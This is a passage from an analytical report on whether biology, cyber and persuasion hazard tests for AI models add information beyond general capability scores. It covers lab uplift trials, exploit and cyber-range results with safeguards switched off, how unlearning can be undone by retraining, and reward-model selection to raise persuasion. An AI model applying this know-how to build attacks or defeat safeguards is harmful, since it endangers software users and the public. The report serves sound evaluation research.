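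Liu and colleagues accept that a model can largely complete all three tasks by writing code. Programming ability, which general scores already include, may therefore explain much of the variation. Every model beat the median expert, but this partly reflects how well the biologists could write Python. Some of them made programming mistakes, and many would normally have used a dedicated design tool for the DNA tasks.

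Liu and colleagues also checked whether skill at the robot task carried over to a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a real robot, and a person passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a better success rate than in simulation. The researchers think the model did worse in simulation because it didn't always check its own work there. The same model can therefore get quite different scores depending on how much feedback it receives.

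SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 before its release compares knowledge tests with agentic tasks more directly. OpenAI gave SecureBio access for a week in April 2026 with its biology content filter switched off. On the four knowledge tests, the model did as follows:

| Knowledge test | GPT-5.5 pre-release | Models that scored higher on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | none |
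| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |

Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the molecular biology questions and over 90% of the human pathogen questions, so its lead on each set may only reflect which questions it answered. The ranking on World Class Biology depends on how refusals are scored. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5.

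The model was therefore at or near the top on knowledge. It also matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three *ABC-Bench* tasks, though it set no records. On another set of agentic tasks, which involve specialised protein-design software, it performed similarly to other frontier models, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

If a single biology factor determined every result, GPT-5.5, the model with the best knowledge, should also have led on the agentic tasks, apart from noise. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence for a second dimension. Other models had already reached 100% on two of the *ABC-Bench* tasks, so GPT-5.5 could only have tied with them there. It also refused 23% of attempts at Screening Evasion, the task with the most room to improve.

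The second dimension, if there is one, may be general agentic skill rather than anything specific to biology. SecureBio's reviewers found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors with its tools, such as submitting a script with faulty indentation. This resembles the split between agentic skill and other abilities that Epoch AI found in ordinary benchmarks. Two general scores, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for agentic work, might predict the biology results well without any biology test. Checking this would require general and biology scores for several dozen models tested under the same conditions.

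### Do biology tests track real uplift?

A hazard test that general scores can't predict might still be weak evidence about harm. Ho and Berg make this criticism of biology tests. They examined the evaluations that eight AI developers reported and concluded that these didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

One argument is that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly on VCT probably can't help much with virology, but a high score is ambiguous because physical obstacles remain. Some tasks are also artificial. ProtocolQA, part of the widely used LAB-Bench set of biology benchmarks, tests whether models can find errors that researchers have inserted into published laboratory instructions, but someone planning an attack could just look up the correct version.

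Ho and Berg think VCT is much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down. They think the tests made the risk hard to rule out, and they don't conclude that it is small. They also think Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

They also found that developers often run private tests only on their own models and publish few details, which limits any statistical comparison with general scores. A test with results for only one developer's models gives few data points for calculating a correlation.

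### A laboratory trial

The 153-person trial mentioned earlier directly tested whether AI models with high benchmark scores give people useful help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous biology. Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute.

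Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded on all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The odds ratio is about 0.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0. It is therefore quite possible that AI doubles the odds of this outcome, but unlikely that it raises them 4.7-fold, the increase the UK's AI Security Institute reported for writing a virus-recovery protocol. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

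The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a model that pooled all five tasks, AI access made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues fitted this model after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

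People who study the subject had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core tasks were 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. Both were too high, so part of the mistake was underestimating how hard the work would be for any beginner.

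Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models that beat experts on tests gave beginners so little help. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Many participants may also not have used the models fully; 40% of the AI group, for example, never uploaded a photograph. But those who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

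### Was the barrier manual skill or bad advice?

The trial appeared to support critics who say that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them before starting any bench work.

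In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct pieces and 12 of them succeeded, which implies a success rate of 21% for the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original rate.

If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong advice at this stage, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The researchers expect future trials to find larger effects.

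This finding weakens one argument against hazard tests. Choosing pieces of DNA is a computational task, so a benchmark can test it without a laboratory. VCT may have been a poor guide to uplift partly because it didn't test that step. A test closer to the work, such as Fragment Design in *ABC-Bench*, could in principle have revealed the weakness. But the newer models are also better at most other things, so a general score might have predicted their improvement at least as well as a biology test.

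*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that critics overstate the importance of manual skill. It distinguishes routine techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers expected. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, so learning the individual techniques wasn't enough.

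The trial can't show whether a biology test helps predict uplift once the general score is known. Everyone in the AI group could use the same collection of models, so the trial produced only one measurement of uplift to compare with the models' many VCT and general scores. Researchers would need to compare models with similar general scores but different biology scores, and see whether people do better with the models that score higher on biology.

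Such a comparison would need about 300 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 69% of people could grow cells with one model and 79% with another. That is roughly four times as many people as in each group of the 2025 trial. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running laboratory trials every six months to check benchmarks against human performance, and identifies a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps in the real world.

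## Do cyberattack tests add information to a general score?

Cyberattack tests have shown large differences between leading models, but no one appears to have published a calculation of how much of those differences a general score predicts. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at breaking into software. Its cyber scores were well above the trend set by earlier models, but its general score was also unusually high, so the cyber results may partly duplicate the information in the general score.

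The correlation of 0.86 between general scores and scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions came from older open models answering multiple-choice questions. Most newer cyber tests require a model to carry out an attack on a practice target, so the correlation doesn't establish whether these tests add information to a general score.

### The Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) presents the Cyber-ECI, a version of the ECI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack, and only one focuses on defence. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many machines.

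Epoch AI compared the scores with their linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

To fit the curves, Epoch AI had to set a maximum achievable score for each benchmark. It chose 65% for ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its 898 known weaknesses allow the kind of attack the test requires. Any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results, because models still score far below it.

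The choice of maximum score matters more on CyberGym, where models have to reproduce known weaknesses and the best scores are close to the maximum. Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Epoch AI set the maximum at 95% but suspects that the benchmark is already saturated. If the true maximum is 85%, the same two scores imply a gap in ability more than twice as large.

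### Was the jump general or specific to cyber?

The deciding quantity is Mythos Preview's residual from a regression of the Cyber-ECI on a general score, with the line fitted to other models.

Epoch AI's 7-month figure is Mythos Preview's lead over the trend in cyber scores over time, not the residual left after predicting its cyber score from its general score. If cyber and general scores had previously risen in step, and Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead on the general score, its cyber residual would be zero. If it was only 2 months ahead on the general score, the other 5 months would be specific to cyber. Epoch AI didn't report a regression of cyber scores on general scores.

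One model's residual would also be imprecise. The interval from 3 to 13 months implies a standard error of about 3 months. If the model's lead on the general score had a similar, independent error, the residual's standard error would be about 4.3 months. A 90% interval would then exclude zero only if the residual exceeded about 7 months, and even a lead that was entirely specific to cyber would barely do so. Residuals from several dozen models would be more informative, provided that the general score excluded cyber benchmarks.

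Some of the indirect evidence suggests a jump in general capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos reports that the company's own general index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. At three times its old rate, the index would get eight months ahead of its trend in four months, so a general jump could be large enough to explain the whole cyber lead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI blogger thezvi finds a general score above trend unsurprising because Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier models.

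Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also attribute the cyber skills to general progress. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they say that the skills followed from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the company did not explicitly train the model to have them.

A competing explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattack tasks. This is speculation, but such training would be practical. A computer can check whether an attack worked, open-source software provides an almost unlimited supply of practice targets, and Anthropic already trained its models on similar coding tasks. Anthropic describes its training data only in broad terms, so outsiders can't check its account.

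Either explanation could account for the pattern of gains. Direct training would raise cyber scores more than other scores, but so would better coding agents, because attacking software depends on reading, writing and running code. Knowing the cause also wouldn't be enough to determine the size of the residual. If a developer trained on cyber tasks while improving everything else at the same rate, there would be no residual. A model with no cyber training could still have a large residual if cyberattack depends more on coding and autonomy than the general score does.

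Growth rates give another indirect comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. METR's results imply 4.2 months for software tasks. A shared general factor would produce similar growth rates, but two skills can also grow at the same rate while different models lead in each.

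Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the cyber trend by a wide margin. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software results shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This is weak evidence that its jump was larger in cyber than in software, since one extra model can't change a fitted trend very much.

### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

An attacker needs at least two technical skills: finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) and building something that uses the weakness to do what the software should prevent (exploit development). The evidence for a jump is strong for exploit development and much weaker for discovery.

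*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Mythos Preview on two recent academic benchmarks. The table also includes an earlier Anthropic test on the Firefox browser. All the weaknesses in these tests already had fixes.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 weaknesses in a browser component | complete attack on 21 | none on the same test software |
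| ExploitGym: 898 weaknesses, two hours each | 157 successes | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 147: weaknesses that Opus 4.6 had found | 181 working exploits | 2 for Opus 4.6 |

One other model completed attacks on two of the ExploitBench weaknesses, but only with its proprietary scaffold. Every model Cheng and colleagues tested could trigger the weaknesses, but the models differed in what they could do next. A test that only measured triggering would have missed most of this difference.

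The Firefox result is less extensive than 181 successes might suggest. In the formal version of the test, a model gets 250 attempts, starting from 50 groups of known crashes. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs. It still outperformed the older models when the researchers removed those two. In all, it used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs, apparently because it had recognised them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

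Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 also can't isolate cyber skill, because Opus 4.6 was weaker overall. A model with a similar general score would be a better comparison. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but it doesn't give the two models' general scores.

Epoch AI looked at real software to measure discovery because the best models had no room left to improve on any public test of it. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to secure their software. More searching would have found more weaknesses even if the new model was no better at finding them than older ones.

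The case of curl, a widely used networking software, suggests that older tools were already good at finding weaknesses. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearest advantages in discovery were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which weaknesses mattered.

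An internal Anthropic test measured both crashing a program and taking control of it on one scale. Carlini and colleagues ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning complete control of the program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades, more than double the figure for Opus 4.6. It reached grade 5 ten times, compared with zero for Opus 4.6.

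The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploit development, so the 7-month lead applies mainly to that skill. A regression on the general score could leave a large residual for exploit development and almost none for discovery. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, describes a system that separates six capabilities when grading test difficulty: discovery, exploit development, reconnaissance, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning. Irregular left out ordinary software engineering because coding benchmarks already cover it. This separation is useful for finding specific variance, but Irregular based it on a review of real operations, not a statistical analysis of models' scores.

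### Cyber ranges and multi-stage scenarios

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills over a long attack. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither range had active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

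AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete run of The Last Ones by any model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. The table also includes GPT-5.5's results from Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

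| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | about 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | – | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to separate closely matched models. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a split of six to three or wider would occur by chance 37% of the time. The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower is also hard to interpret, because the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

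Counting only complete runs also magnifies small differences. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 96.3% of the time completes 30% of its runs. Raising that success rate to 98.4% doubles the completion rate to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a general score could accurately predict the success rate at each step and still seem to miss a large jump in complete runs. The average number of steps completed is a better measure for a regression, though developers and journalists tend to report complete runs.

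Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes another test of long attacks. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds new environments for them, and it keeps them private so that they can't leak into training data. It argues that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between routes or recover from their own mistakes. Epoch AI collected these completion rates from developers' reports, after confirming with Irregular that results from different companies were comparable:

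| Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |

Completion rates magnify differences here too, so the zeros for Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, both strong general models, aren't clear evidence that a general score fails to predict cyber skill. If a test has ten equally hard stages, a model that passes each stage 88% of the time will complete 28% of its attempts, while one that passes each stage 60% of the time will complete under 1%. Gemini 3 Pro was also about five months older than Mythos Preview.

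The zeros show that a straight line from general score to completion rate would fit badly. Both models scored zero, but one might have stopped at the first stage and the other just before the end. Evaluators would need the number of stages each model completed to calculate useful residuals.

### Saturation, checkpoints and token budgets

ExploitBench and ExploitGym were hard enough to show a gap in cyberattack ability between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Before these benchmarks came out, some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at cyberattack as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says their evidence was misleading, partly because many of the benchmarks they used were close to saturated. On Cybench, for example, Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each.

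The other reason is that some of the tests used the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The two checkpoints therefore need separate rows in any regression. Pairing the newer checkpoint's cyber result with the earlier one's general score could produce a residual unrelated to cyber skill.

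A model's score also depends on how many tokens evaluators let it use. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving at that limit. More recent models gained the most from larger budgets, so a small budget understates their lead over older ones.

AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more. With the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The one task that separated the two models therefore measured token efficiency as well as skill.

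### How much of a cyber score comes from the test software?

Some apparent cyber residuals come from errors in how the test runs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks, using ten models from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4. The tasks were mostly questions about security knowledge and analysis.

In a regression on general scores, a testing mistake can look like a large weakness in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the test limited answers to five tokens, which was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed. It scored 81.4% with a workable limit. On another benchmark, the test software stopped reading Qwen3.6's output before the model had given its answer, which lowered its score by 85.9 points.

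Berriche and colleagues then reran all the benchmarks with consistent settings. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the computer-security questions from MMLU, the original and corrected rankings had a correlation of −0.47. All four models specialised for cybersecurity fell three to seven places on this benchmark.

That result is a reason for caution about claims that direct training has raised cyber scores. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a small specialised model that competes with much larger ones on cybersecurity benchmarks. Part of its performance could come from a better fit with the test's answer format.

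In a principal component analysis of the 23 tasks, the first component explained 95.25% of the variance. This is the closest published result to the missing regression, and it suggests these tasks mostly measure one thing. But Berriche and colleagues did not include a general score, so they can't show whether that one thing is general ability or a broad skill in cybersecurity. The wide range of models also makes it easier for one component to explain a high share of the variance, as with the general benchmarks.

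Some tasks still ranked the models differently. Two benchmarks both test how well models rate the severity of weaknesses, yet their rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.29, meaning that they put about 64% of model pairs in the same order. Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different scoring rules. Comparisons between individual models can therefore be unreliable even when the first component explains 95% of the variance. That figure is also little evidence about exploit development, which these tasks hardly test.

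### Results from late 2026

Claude Mythos 5, released in June after Mythos Preview, was modestly better on cyber tests. Barry's later update, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Calculating the lag on the general ECI for the same day would show whether open models are further behind in cyber than in general capability.

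AISI also built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't describe the public versions.

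GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but given GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, the difference between the two models was clearly large. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, which worked with AISI on the ranges, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

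The models' general scores were much closer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores put the models in the right order, but a four-point gap gave little reason to expect that one would always succeed and the other always fail. General capability alone could explain this result if success rises steeply with ECI and Zero Energy's difficulty lies between the two models. Alternatively, GPT-6 Astra could have gained cyber skill that its general score doesn't capture. Pass-or-fail results for two models can't distinguish these possibilities.

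Testing a third model, Claude Fable 5.1, could help show whether software engineering skill explains GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy. Claude Fable 5.1 has an ECI of 164, two points below GPT-6 Astra, but it leads by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering. If it failed on Zero Energy with the same budget and its safeguards off, software engineering skill would be a poor explanation for that success. AISI says it expects to test models from other developers.

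## Can a hazardous skill change while general ability stays the same?

A model's hazardous skills and hazard-test results can change in ways that a general score would barely show. Researchers have removed so much of models' hazardous biology knowledge that the models did little better than guessing on tests of it, while their general scores fell by only a few points. Researchers have also made models more persuasive without making them larger. Developers can change a hazard-test result by adding safeguards, without changing the skill itself.

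### Why interventions are a stronger test

A correlation between general scores and hazard scores reflects how developers have trained models so far. If they all train on similar text and improve everything at once, hazardous and ordinary skills rise together whether or not one depends on the other. An intervention changes only one part of a model's training or instructions. If the hazard score then changes and the general score doesn't, the past correlation may not hold for the next model.

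Suppose a hazard test correlates at 0.90 with the general score. Developers then remove the hazardous knowledge from a fifth of the models, chosen without regard to general score, and these models all score two standard deviations below the old average on the test. The correlation across all the models falls to 0.60, although no model's general ability has changed.

Interventions also help to decide whether the general factor reflects one ability behind performance on all the tasks (the deep explanation) or separate abilities that developers happen to improve together (the contingent explanation).

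### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is extra training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge. WMDP's creators published an unlearning method alongside their questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first penalty applies to hazardous papers and code. It pushes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, towards those it produces when told it is a novice in the subject. The second applies to Wikipedia text and penalises any departure from the original activations. The weight α sets how strongly training protects ordinary knowledge.

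The researchers tried this on two open models. All the scores are percentages, and guessing would earn 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Zephyr lost 89% of its above-chance biology score but only 4% of its above-chance MMLU score. For Yi, the losses were 88% and 8%. The altered Zephyr's biology score was 35 points below the 64% that a straight line through the two original models' scores would predict.

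Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. One lowered the biology score by 6 points and MMLU by 13. The MMLU loss was so large because the method was imprecise, so it doesn't show that hazardous knowledge and general ability are inseparable. Newer methods have continued to reduce the side effects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces one that produces lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU, the later form of the 2024 method.

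It is less clear that unlearning removes the knowledge. In the WMDP paper, simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the altered models' activations did only slightly better than guessing, which suggested the knowledge was gone. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could consistently undo existing protections of this kind with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Learning a subject from nothing should take much longer, so the models had probably kept much of what they seemed to have lost. A low hazard score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do if someone retrained it.

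### Leaving the knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning the hazardous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. In the main phase of training, their filter removed every document containing at least two entries from a list of about 6,200 terms, such as the names of virus families and laboratory methods, which came to 8.4% of the documents. In a shorter final phase, a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones.

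| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Without "shortcut" questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Filtered | 41.2 | 33.9 | 44.7 |

Shortcut questions, which models can answer from the answer options alone, are a problem for hazard tests generally. Three other models could answer 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions this way. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model trained with a stricter filter still scored 49% on the shortcut questions, though it had seen little of the relevant biology. Part of a WMDP score therefore reflects general test-taking skill, which would make WMDP scores correlate with general capability scores even if hazardous knowledge didn't.

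Without those questions, filtering removed about half of the above-chance biology score and 5% of the above-chance MMLU score. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the answer options and had the models rate each possible answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also checked whether the filtered models were merely unused to multiple-choice tests. Extra practice on such questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so the gap remained.

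This removal was far more durable than unlearning. The filtered models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, soon stopped working even when further training used only Wikipedia articles. The filtered models would eventually learn the subject with enough data, but the researchers think good data would be expensive to collect; WMDP's dataset cost over $200,000.

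However, filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to use them. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Factual knowledge can fall while general ability stays the same, as the contingent explanation predicts, but the ability to read and reason about a hazardous passage seems to come with general ability. Scores on a hazard test that allows web search should therefore follow the general score more closely than scores on one that relies on memory.

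A small fall in MMLU can also hide a larger loss in subjects close to the target. O'Brien and colleagues classify only four of MMLU's 57 subjects as biological. If scores on those four fell from 60% to 40%, and each subject counted equally, the MMLU average would fall by 1.4 points. Some methods do damage knowledge of neighbouring subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable sections of a trained model. Deleting those sections also removed knowledge of adjacent subjects, whereas suppressing the answers alone left it in place. These results show that a model can lose hazardous biology and keep its general ability, but they show less clearly that it can keep the rest of its biology.

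*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related technique that assigns the target subject to its own set of parameters during the original training. In the 2026 experiments, applying its rule to an already trained model had little effect, with the WMDP score staying at 68.4%, because the other parameters already held the knowledge.

Early evidence suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models might have been expected to learn more from whatever the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. On medical text, the largest filtered models did only as well as unfiltered models trained with about 7,000 times less compute. The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters,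 so the trend may not continue to frontier scale.

Developers of specialised biological models also filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's leave out many viral proteins. Ordinary benchmarks can't test these models, so the natural comparison is between their performance on viral and non-viral sequences. That could show whether one biological skill depends on another, but not whether either depends on the general capability factor.

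### Making models more persuasive

The best evidence on raising a skill without raising general ability concerns political persuasion, which someone could misuse in an influence campaign. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, a model tried to move a person towards an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured agreement with that position on a 100-point scale and compared the average with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

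They varied model size, post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text) and the instructions in the prompt.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times more training compute, identical post-training | +1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, open models | +2.32 |
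| Reward model chooses each reply, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

Persuasion rises with scale when models receive the same post-training. But among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, which covered a roughly 350-fold range of estimated compute, ten times more compute added an estimated 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training could therefore obscure the effect of scale.

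The GPT-4o result is the largest in the table, but it doesn't separate a change in persuasion from a change in general ability. The two versions were about the same scale, yet OpenAI's new post-training may have improved both. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by compute and did not report general-ability scores.

The reward-model experiment holds general ability constant more convincingly. A reward model is trained to score another model's outputs. Here it predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies would be, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The model writing the replies didn't change, so its scores on ordinary benchmarks wouldn't change either. With the reward model, an open model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, level with or above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At the rate in the table's second row, a gain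 of 2.32 points corresponds to about 19 times more training compute.

However, the small model's replies were chosen by a much larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. The experiment therefore shows that a system's hazardous skill can be well above what its main model's general score suggests, but not that a small model can become this persuasive on its own.

Much of the improvement came from making more checkable claims. Their number per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experimental conditions. When told to rely on information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Prompting doesn't train a model, so some of what looks like a new skill was an ability the model already had but wasn't using, and a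 hazard test with a plain prompt would have missed it.

### Safeguards change the score and leave the skill

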